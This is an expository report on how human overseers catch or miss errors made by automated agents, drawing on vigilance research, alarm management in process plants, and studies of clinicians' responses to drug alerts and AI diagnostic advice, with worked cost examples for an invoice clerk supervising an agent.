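Suppose the clerk supervises two invoice agents, each with 40 flagged invoices a day that contain 5 errors. The clerk catches 75% of the errors, or 7.5 a day. If the company adds a third agent and the catch rate drops to 50%, the clerk still catches 7.5 errors a day, but out of 15 instead of 10. At the old rate, the clerk would have caught 11.25, so the drop costs the company $1,875 a day. A second clerk could check the third agent's flagged invoices in two hours for $80.

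## Keeping attention on rare failures

A clerk who has time to read every flagged invoice can still miss errors. Psychologists have found three reasons: attention declines during a long watch (the vigilance decrement), people tend to miss targets that seldom appear, and they become complacent about a machine that usually works. All three can affect the same clerk at once, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

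### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft missed more submarines as their patrols went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes Mackworth's test. People watched a 6-inch pointer move around a blank white dial, one step a second. Every two minutes or so it skipped a step, which they had to report. They missed more skips after the first half hour and did no better for the rest of the session. Those who took a half-hour break at that point recovered fully.

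The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy falls by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly afterwards. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories where people detected roughly 67% to 85% of signals at the start of a watch and 50% to 75% at the end. Even fresh observers therefore missed roughly 15% to 33% of signals, and breaks cannot prevent those misses.

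Mackworth also had some people wait for a telephone call while they watched. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when someone called and urged them to try harder. Telling people in advance to be especially attentive had no effect, so the interruption probably helped more than the encouragement.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. An observer may become worse at telling signals from ordinary events, or may demand more evidence before reporting one. Counting false alarms helps separate these explanations, because a more cautious observer reports fewer real signals and fewer imaginary ones. According to the National Academies, growing caution often explains the decline, and sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with fast or barely visible signals. *The vigilance decrement* adds a third explanation, that people stop paying attention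 for a while. A clerk checking invoices needs encouragement to query doubtful ones if the problem is too much caution, but needs a break if it is daydreaming.

Watching is also more tiring than it looks. For *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator*, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) trained university students to act as reactor operators. Detecting changes was always harder than checking equipment or carrying out a response, and it produced a higher workload. Giving the automation more freedom doesn't reliably help. *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, compared automation that waited for consent with automation that went ahead unless the operator objected. Going ahead without waiting sped up some responses, but in some scenarios it increased time pressure and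 workload, particularly on simpler tasks.

### Rare targets

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the vigilance experiments could not settle whether screeners miss rare targets, because Mackworth's skips vanished at once, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener moves on. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this by having people search simulated baggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

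Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, experts missed 30% of cancers when cancer was as rare as it is in clinical screening, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards.

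People also adjust to how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A clerk who is good at finding duplicate invoices may therefore still miss a type of fraud that turns up twice a year.

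Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that when targets are rare, people typically demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. They may also get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to attention drifting from the task. If so, the effect of rarity is more like the vigilance decrement than one would expect from the difference between watching a moving pointer and searching an X-ray.

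Routing software gives the clerk a short list on which one invoice in eight has an error, compared with one in 50 across all the invoices. If the clerk's performance changed as much as the mammographers' did, the clerk would catch 88% of the errors on the short list but only 70% in a full review. Routing would then be cheaper, at $1,880 a day compared with $2,000 for full review. If the clerk caught 75% either way, full review would be cheaper. The mammographers' rates may not apply to invoices, so the company would have to measure its own.

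### Automation that usually works

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh produced the first experimental evidence of complacency in 1993. Their participants used a simplified flight simulator, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while supervising an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in when the system missed a fault. The system caught a constant 87.5% or 56.25% of faults for some participants, and alternated between these two rates every 10 minutes for others.

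People whose system had constant reliability detected about 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose system varied in reliability detected about 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected the system's failures very well whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency in the first experiment therefore came from having other things to do. When people are busy, they give the least attention to the part of the work that seems to run without their help.

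The invoice clerk receives a proposed answer and decides whether to check it, rather than watching gauges. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues have studied tasks closer to this. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, an automatic aid diagnosed it and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against the system's readings before acting on it. The researchers knew which readings were needed to check each diagnosis, so they could measure how much checking people skipped.

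People generally checked less than they needed to. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, five of the 24 people followed it, and they tended to be those who had checked least. Before the experiment, the researchers had told one group that the aid could fail and had let another group experience wrong diagnoses during training. The second group checked more, although still not enough. With only five people following the wrong diagnosis, the experiment was too small to establish whether this training prevented such mistakes.

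In a later study, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that some people opened every reading they needed to check the advice and still followed it when it was wrong. They either explained away the contradiction or looked at the readings without taking them in. A log showing that the clerk opened the delivery note is therefore weak evidence that the clerk compared it with the invoice.

### What applies to an agent's log

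The clock test is a good model for watching an agent work live, where an action can scroll past in a second, but a weaker one for reading a log, because the entries stay put and the reader sets the pace. Results for complex tasks also conflict. The National Academies describe one experiment in which people monitoring three displays got worse from the first signal, and others in which people monitored as many as 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. People catch fewer problems over a long session of approvals, which suggests that self-paced work offers only partial protection against this decline.

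Rarity and complacency both directly affect how people read an agent's log. Complacency probably has the larger effect, because reading the log is almost nobody's only job. A clerk who reads it between phone calls and month-end accounts is like the participants who had to fly and manage fuel as well. Flagging 40 of 400 invoices may make this worse by drawing the clerk's attention to those 40 and leading them to assume the other 360 are fine.

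### When alarms stop helping

Process plants have long used alarms because operators can't be expected to spot every problem by watching. For example, when the level in a tank rises above a set value, the control system sounds a buzzer, flashes a light and displays a message. The operator silences the buzzer by acknowledging the alarm, but the light stays on until the level returns to normal. If the level hovers around the set value, the alarm can switch on and off repeatedly. Engineers prevent this by adding a short delay or requiring the level to fall further before the alarm resets.

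The UK Health and Safety Executive says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and leave enough time to carry it out. A system that breaks these rules can cause an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives the example of a flood that starts when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

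On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Liquid built up behind a valve that had closed but that the control system showed as open. Operators spent hours trying to stabilise the plant, but liquid eventually overfilled a vessel in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded and injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

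HSE's 1997 report on the accident found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. At one alarm every 2.4 seconds, even a more alert operator could not have read them. The plant had too many alarms, poorly prioritized, and its displays gave no overview to help the operators see where the liquid was going.

People learn to ignore alarms long before the number of alarms surges. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) describes a gas plant at Longford in Australia, where an explosion killed two people in 1998. Operators there faced 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. During one incident, they received 8,500.

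### The benchmarks and how plants reach them

Two documents set the usual targets. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, which published a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024. ISA-18.2 is an American standard that the ISA, a society of automation engineers, issued in 2009 and updated in 2016. The IChemE Safety Centre brings their figures together for a single operator's console:

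| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms still active after about a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Many more high-priority alarms |

One alarm every 10 minutes is 144 a day. The Energy Institute's comparison gives actual averages of 1,200 a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation.

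Plants close the gap through alarm rationalisation, in which operators, engineers and safety specialists go through the alarms and justify each one:

1. They write down what counts as an alarm, how to set priorities and who is responsible.
2. They measure the current system and find the "bad actors", a few alarms that go off constantly for no good reason.
3. They ask what the operator should do about each alarm and how much time there is to do it. If there is nothing to do, they remove the alarm or turn it into an ordinary log entry.
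4. They apply the proposed changes to the past month's or year's alarms to see what difference the changes would have made.
5. They approve and record the changes, then keep measuring.

Fixing "bad actors", the alarms that go off most often, is the cheapest step but may not be enough. At one petrochemical plant described by the Energy Institute, nine alarms caused 85% of alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed others. This cut the average rate by 26%, from 10 alarms every 10 minutes to just over seven.

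The targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees, according to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*. Experiments only partly support the targets. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. presented alarms every one, four or eight seconds, of which 2%, 6% or 10% mattered. The number of important alarms people detected varied with the speed but not with the share that mattered. This does not fit well with the research on rare targets, though a range of 2% to 10% may be too narrow to show an effect.

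Stanton et al. also warn that blocking alarms deprives operators of information, and recommend defining and presenting alarms better instead. In *From managing to optimizing alarms*, Slaugenhaupt similarly argues that good alarms depend more on making the right choices than on reaching a specific number. The number is still useful as a sign of poor choices.

### A budget for notifications

At one notification every 10 minutes, a clerk can receive 48 in an eight-hour day. That total must include notifications from every agent the clerk supervises and from any other software that interrupts, because the benchmark is per person. According to the alarm guides, twice that rate, or 96 a day, is the most a person can manage over the long term.

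The 40 flagged invoices would use up most of this budget if each one interrupted the clerk, but most can wait in a list until the clerk is ready to read them. The agent should interrupt only when a delay would cause problems, for example when it has stopped working or a doubtful payment is about to go out. If about 5% of 48 daily notifications are high priority, the clerk should see two or three of those a day. A message such as "invoice 212 processed successfully" requires no response, so it belongs in the log. Hospitals have a similar problem with medication alerts.

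An office can't copy the flood threshold, because a clerk who needs 3 minutes per invoice can handle only three in 10 minutes. If the order database fails for an hour, an agent that reports every affected invoice will send 50 notifications about one problem. It should send one that names the database and lists the invoices. The company can test such rules on last month's logs, as plants do with alarms, by counting the notifications the rules would have produced and the known errors they would have left unreported.

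### Which remedies work

Accidents and plant experience provide good support for cutting useless notifications, though not for the exact targets. Cutting them frees time and makes the remaining messages more likely to matter, but it doesn't reduce the errors the agent fails to flag. HSE is also cautious about how much protection an alarm can provide. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, it says that if a plant relies on an alarm and the operator's response to reduce a risk more than tenfold, they should be treated as a safety instrumented system, a category with its own technical standard. A tenfold reduction would mean catching 90% of errors.

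The clearest laboratory evidence is for shorter watches. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline, adding to Mackworth's result with a half-hour break. According to Noyes's history of this research, feedback also helped Mackworth's participants, as did amphetamines in the short term. The clerk could read flagged invoices ten at a time in four half-hour sessions, with other work in between. If the company has two people reading all day, they could swap with colleagues every half hour. Either schedule adds little expense as long as the other work needs doing anyway. Rotation doesn't make errors more common, though, and the next person may trust the agent just as much.

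Giving a bored overseer something else to do can backfire, as it did for the people who had to fly and manage fuel. It works better if the extra task is part of the job they are supervising. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the same kind of flight simulator, but had some participants take over the gauges from the automation for 10 minutes. After the automation resumed, those participants detected significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. The clerk could process 20 invoices a day without the agent, which would add an hour of work and cost $40 if the agent would otherwise have handled them. Nobody has established that the benefit lasts a day in office work, so the company would have to compare catch rates with and without the practice.

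Varying the automation's reliability produced the largest improvement in the 1993 experiment, but no company should make its agent worse on purpose. Having the clerk occasionally take over part of the work is a better way to interrupt a long run of apparent success. Showing the clerk the agent's record for each kind of invoice also helps.

Several studies support giving people practice with failures. Bahner and colleagues found that it increased checking. The National Academies cite several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when they had become rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection,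 and they also increased false alarms. At the invoice company, a clerk might spend 10 minutes before each session checking past invoices, half of them wrong, and see the right answer after each one. The practice invoices should include every important kind of error, since practice with duplicates may not help clerks recognise fraud.

Placing known errors among the live work is less certain to improve attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case. Known errors are still useful for measuring what share of errors people catch.

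### Whether anyone should be watching

Some researchers think all these remedies treat a problem designers should not have created. Hancock (2013) argues in *In Search of Vigilance* that the vigilance decrement comes largely from badly designed tasks and displays, which force people to watch for things they have little reason to care about. On this view, a company that needs someone to watch an agent for hours should redesign the work instead of scheduling breaks.

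This is right for errors that a program can find, such as duplicate invoices. But a program can only detect errors that someone has thought to define, and only if it has the facts it needs. An invoice for consulting work may have no delivery note, and perhaps only a manager in another department knows whether the consultant did any work. Fraudsters also change their methods in response to the checks. And as Bainbridge pointed out about alarms, somebody still has to notice when the detector fails.

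Instead of watching continuously, the clerk can read a random 20 of the 360 unflagged invoices each day, which takes an hour. With three errors among the 360, the sample will contain one only about every six working days, so this check won't save much money directly. But if the agent starts making a new, unflagged error on 10% of invoices, there is an 88% chance that the first day's sample will include at least one, though the clerk still has to recognise it.

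## Getting overrides right

A clerk who opens the right invoice still has to decide whether the agent has made a mistake. Hospitals offer the most evidence on how people make such decisions, because prescribing software has interrupted doctors with warnings for decades and newer software suggests diagnoses. Doctors dismiss most of the warnings, but in experiments they often accept the software's wrong diagnoses.

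Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A person overrides 12 of them, including 6 of the wrong ones.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 84 | 4 | 88 |
| Person overrides | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The final decision is right in the 84 cases where the person accepted good advice, and in the 6 where they rejected bad advice, as long as they replaced it with something correct. That makes 90%, the same as the machine's accuracy alone. The person caught 60% of the machine's errors but also overrode 6 correct recommendations.

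Like an approval rate, the override rate of 12% doesn't show whether the person stopped the right things. It is more useful to know the catch rate (6 of 10 wrong recommendations), the share of overrides that were right (6 of 12) and the share of correct recommendations the person rejected (6 of 90, or 6.7%).

Accuracy can also mislead, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. At the invoice company, a wrong payment costs $500 and blocking a correct one costs $25. If the 100 recommendations were payments, accepting them all would cost $5,000. With the 12 overrides, four wrong payments would still go through and six correct ones would be blocked, costing 4 × $500 + 6 × $25 = $2,150. The overrides would save $2,850, even though accuracy would stay the same.

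The same two costs show when to block a payment. If *p* is the chance that it is wrong, blocking is worthwhile when

*p* × $500 > (1 − *p*) × $25

which means when *p* is above 4.8%, or about one in 21. A good clerk may therefore block many payments that turn out to be fine, and a manager who complains about each one will teach the clerk to let errors through. The balance can be different in medicine, where withholding a drug that a patient needs may do more harm than the side effect the software warned about.

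### Why doctors dismiss most drug alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results, and may show an alert. The doctor can override the alert by confirming the prescription anyway. This override lets an action go ahead, whereas overriding an agent usually stops one. So a doctor who clicks without thinking overrides the software, while someone in an accounts office who does the same approves the agent's work.

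Heleen van der Sijs managed the introduction of software that alerts doctors to drug safety problems at a university hospital in Rotterdam, where doctors admitted that they often dismissed alerts without reading them. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) reprints a 2006 review of 17 papers in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Rates have stayed high. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that the software in two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and that staff overrode 95% of all alerts.

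Many alerts are wrong or useless, so these rates don't show that doctors are careless. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a widely used model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were correct, so a doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden the other 88%.

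To find out whether overrides were justified, researchers have pharmacists or doctors compare them with the patients' records, using criteria set in advance. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies of overrides. Some of their results show how little the override rate reveals:

| Alerts | Overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
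|---|---|---|
| Kidney function, intensive care | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Allergies, one teaching hospital | 81.9% | 96.5% |
| Duplicate drugs, same hospital | 51.9% | 98.0% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients, intensive care | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Intensive care staff overrode nearly every kidney alert and were usually right, because about half the overridden alerts concerned routine doses of minerals such as potassium. Outpatient doctors overrode fewer kidney alerts but were usually wrong. Alerts about older patients had the lowest override rate, and those overrides were the most often wrong, though reviewers judged only 21 of them.

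The percentages are not precise estimates for ordinary doctors because the researchers chose which overrides to review. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the source of the primary care figure, examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. The hospitals in that study had already screened out unimportant alerts, and clinicians still overrode 60% of the rest.

People can miss useful alerts among the others. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.6 million drug alerts and reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, shown to 112 primary care clinicians. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less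 likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Clinicians also didn't become less responsive to six new reminders as the months passed, which suggests that the number of reminders and their repetition matter more than familiarity with any one of them. However, the study compared different clinicians, so something else about those who received many reminders could explain part of the difference. Van der Sijs also cites a hospital where override rates for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years.

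### Harm after a bad override

Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined harm, and according to the review, all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. In the intensive care study, which gives the clearest comparison, reviewers who did not know whether an override had been appropriate looked for injuries that the drug might have caused. They found 16.5 for every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. They were certain that the drug was the cause in only 4 of 56 injuries, and many of the rest were abnormal heart readings that could have had other causes.

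Two of the other four studies look less alarming in van der Sijs's account. Reviewers judged that preventable harm followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other.

The benefit to patients is also unclear. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts about doubled the odds that a clinician would change a prescription. The odds of the harm the alerts were meant to prevent fell by 14%, but the 95% interval ran from a 44% fall to a 34% rise. Alerts may therefore help somewhat, but getting doctors to accept more of them would not necessarily make patients safer. As van der Sijs points out, a doctor who cancels a correct prescription because of an alert has also made a medication error.

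### Following wrong advice

Accepting bad advice is the opposite mistake, and it leaves no override to review. Researchers study it by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

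| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Wrong suggestions would probably lower accuracy in clinics too, but the size of the drop may differ, because real systems are wrong much less often than this one and no patient depended on the answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which accuracy was also lower with wrong advice than with no advice. The review adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

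An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but the drop is too large to ignore. A clerk checking an invoice that the AI hasn't flagged is in a similar position.

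Language models present their advice in fluent prose, which could make errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this risk. According to Sánchez, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a model's suggestions when they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so the training did not make them immune, though the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

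Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, now an old model. The median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions or asked poor questions, but the trial did not measure which. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

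Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether specialists' notes differed when a chatbot had helped prepare the consultation. A classifier could barely distinguish them from notes written without the chatbot, so the specialists were probably not copying its assessments wholesale. The comparison does not show what they would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

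The timing of advice could partly explain why doctors dismiss nine drug alerts in ten while radiologists follow wrong suggestions. A drug alert arrives after the doctor has chosen a treatment and has a reason to defend it, whereas a radiologist sees the suggested rating before settling on one. No study here compares the two directly, and alerts are also wrong more often, which may be another reason doctors dismiss them. If timing matters, a clerk reviewing an agent's work is more like the radiologist, because the clerk sees the agent's proposal before forming a view.

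### Measuring both mistakes

The alert studies examine what clinicians overrode, and the experiments with wrong advice examine what they accepted. Neither fills in all four cells of the table, and routine hospital figures provide even less. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined how to measure alert fatigue, and only three reported how often overrides were inappropriate. The paper recommends recording how often people respond to appropriate alerts and treating a large, lasting drop from the baseline rate as fatigue. This is better than tracking the override rate, because ignoring useless alerts would not count against anyone.

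The invoice company can estimate all four cells by checking a sample of each kind of decision. Suppose the clerk reviews 200 flagged invoices in a week, blocks 30 and accepts 170. A colleague who can see neither the agent's proposal nor the clerk's decision rechecks all 30 blocked invoices and a random 34 of the accepted ones. The colleague finds errors in 18 of the blocked invoices and 2 of the accepted ones. Since the sample was a fifth of the accepted invoices, all 170 probably included about 10 with errors.

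| | Payment correct | Payment wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk accepts | About 160 | About 10 | 170 |
| Clerk blocks | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The estimated catch rate on flagged invoices is 18 / 28, or 64%, and 60% of the blocks were right. The recheck takes 3.2 hours and costs $128. Two errors are too few for a reliable estimate, so the company should combine several weeks of results. It also needs an agreed standard for what counts as an error. Medical reviewers managed this well in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, where pairs of them agreed closely on which overrides were appropriate.

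### Making people think first

If seeing the advice first is part of the problem, the overseer could decide before seeing it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people making decisions about food. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

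People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they received a suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may be least helpful to people who tend to accept advice without thinking. The participants were not professionals doing their own jobs, and the experiment could not show whether the effect would last through months of daily use.

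Deciding first can also make people stick to their own mistakes. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians might have kept their first diagnosis when GPT-4 contradicted it, but they did not test this.

The software could show the invoice clerk the invoice, the order and the delivery note, and reveal the agent's proposal only after the clerk has recorded a decision. If this adds a minute to each of the 40 flagged invoices, it costs only about $27 a day and pays for itself if the clerk catches one more error every 19 working days. Doing this for all 400 invoices would make little sense, because the clerk would be doing the agent's job again.

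### Explanations

An explanation should help people reject bad advice if they can check the reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

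Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis. Some of this gain may have come from better advice rather than from the explanations, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this also removed cases in which the advice could have made the most difference.

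Their figures for wrong advice are more worrying:

| What GPT-4 gave | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Five possible diagnoses, compared with the first on the list | 63% to 80% |

Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. They agreed with wrong diagnoses most often when GPT-4 gave a list, a format meant to encourage them to consider alternatives. The list may not have caused the whole difference, because some of these radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided and GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in different formats. Whether the explanation was correct had little effect on whether people followed the advice.

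An explanation is most useful when it includes something the overseer can check quickly. If an agent writes only "The supplier confirmed the new account", the clerk has to trust the agent. The clerk can see that someone still needs to call the supplier if the agent writes "The new account number came from an email received on Tuesday; nobody has called the supplier."

### Fewer alerts, firmer stops and written reasons

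Removing useless alerts is the obvious response to high override rates. In 2015, the hospital in the intensive care study replaced software it had refined over the years with a commercial system. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and clinicians overrode certain types much more often. Repeats are a good place to start cutting, since Ancker and colleagues found that about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts repeated one that the same clinician had seen for the same patient that year. Similarly, an invoice clerk who has approved a supplier's monthly price difference should not have to approve it again each month unless the amount changes.

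Removing whole categories of alerts is riskier. Van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists which of 24 frequently overridden alerts the hospital could safely turn off for everyone, and found few. Labelling alerts by seriousness kept doctors better informed, but they overrode more alerts.

Another option is to make important warnings hard to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system with three levels of alert. The system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the firmness of the alerts may not be the only reason the rates differed. A high interception rate also doesn't show that the rule behind an alert is correct. Van der Sijs mentions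 a system that never let doctors override a penicillin allergy alert, although allergy records are often incomplete or only partly correct.

A firm stop makes more sense for invoices, because a delayed payment seldom hurts anyone. If the company held all 40 flagged invoices for a full investigation, it would spend 35 × $25 = $875 on the 35 correct ones. Having the clerk read them instead costs $80. The other 5 invoices contain errors, and each error the clerk misses costs another $500. Holding everything is therefore cheaper if the clerk catches less than about 68% of the flagged errors, assuming the investigation finds them all and suppliers will tolerate the wait.

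Many hospitals also ask for a reason when a doctor overrides an alert. Van der Sijs hoped this would make doctors think again and show the hospital which alerts to fix. But the Saudi hospitals had no recorded reason for 37.7% of overrides, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons, such as "will monitor", revealed little. Choosing "will monitor" from a menu doesn't mean anyone monitored the patient. A reason is more useful if someone else can verify it, so the clerk's record of a call about a new account should include the time and the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the number.

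### Overriding an agent that has already acted

A drug alert concerns one decision and appears before the patient receives the drug. An agent may have acted dozens of times before anyone objects. Suppose the clerk notices at noon that the agent has treated a short delivery as a rounding difference. The agent has handled 200 invoices since the morning and may have made the same mistake on 30 of them. If so, blocking only the invoice on the screen would leave 29 errors in place, and the agent would make more in the afternoon.

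Unlike a hospital's "cancel" button, the override therefore has to let the clerk stop the agent from using the faulty rule, find the other invoices the rule affected, and reverse whatever the agent did with them. Even for a single invoice, stopping the payment may not be enough. If the agent has already marked the order as complete, the warehouse will not chase the missing boxes.

This also raises the cost of a mistaken override. A doctor who wrongly cancels a prescription can enter it again, but a clerk who wrongly stops an agent halfway through a batch may leave some records updated and others not. The $25 estimate for a blocked invoice would then be too low, and the clerk should require stronger evidence to stop the whole batch than to hold one payment.

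Overrides also become harder to count. In the noon example, the log contains one override, but the clerk may have found 30 errors or only one, depending on what happened next. The company should count the errors the clerk corrected and record how many the agent had made before the clerk stepped in.

The medical findings on silence and wrong suggestions probably apply to agents too, because an agent also proposes an answer and leaves some problems unmarked. It is less certain that they apply to long written reports. Ekstrom (2026) notes in *Beyond Time Saved* that researchers have studied automation bias well for single recommendations, but that its effect is an open question when AI writes the whole account of a medical visit. An agent's report on a day's invoices is much more like that account than like an alert.

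Some of the extra work can go into the override form. The form could require the clerk to enter which fact or rule was wrong, then list every other invoice for which the agent relied on it and hold any of those payments that have not yet gone out. This would give the clerk a practical reason to be specific, because a vague entry such as "looks odd" would return no invoices to check.

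## Checking finished work

The doctors and radiologists in the previous section mostly judged one recommendation at a time. A clerk who opens a finished payment sees only the result of a series of decisions, and the payment looks complete whether or not it is right.

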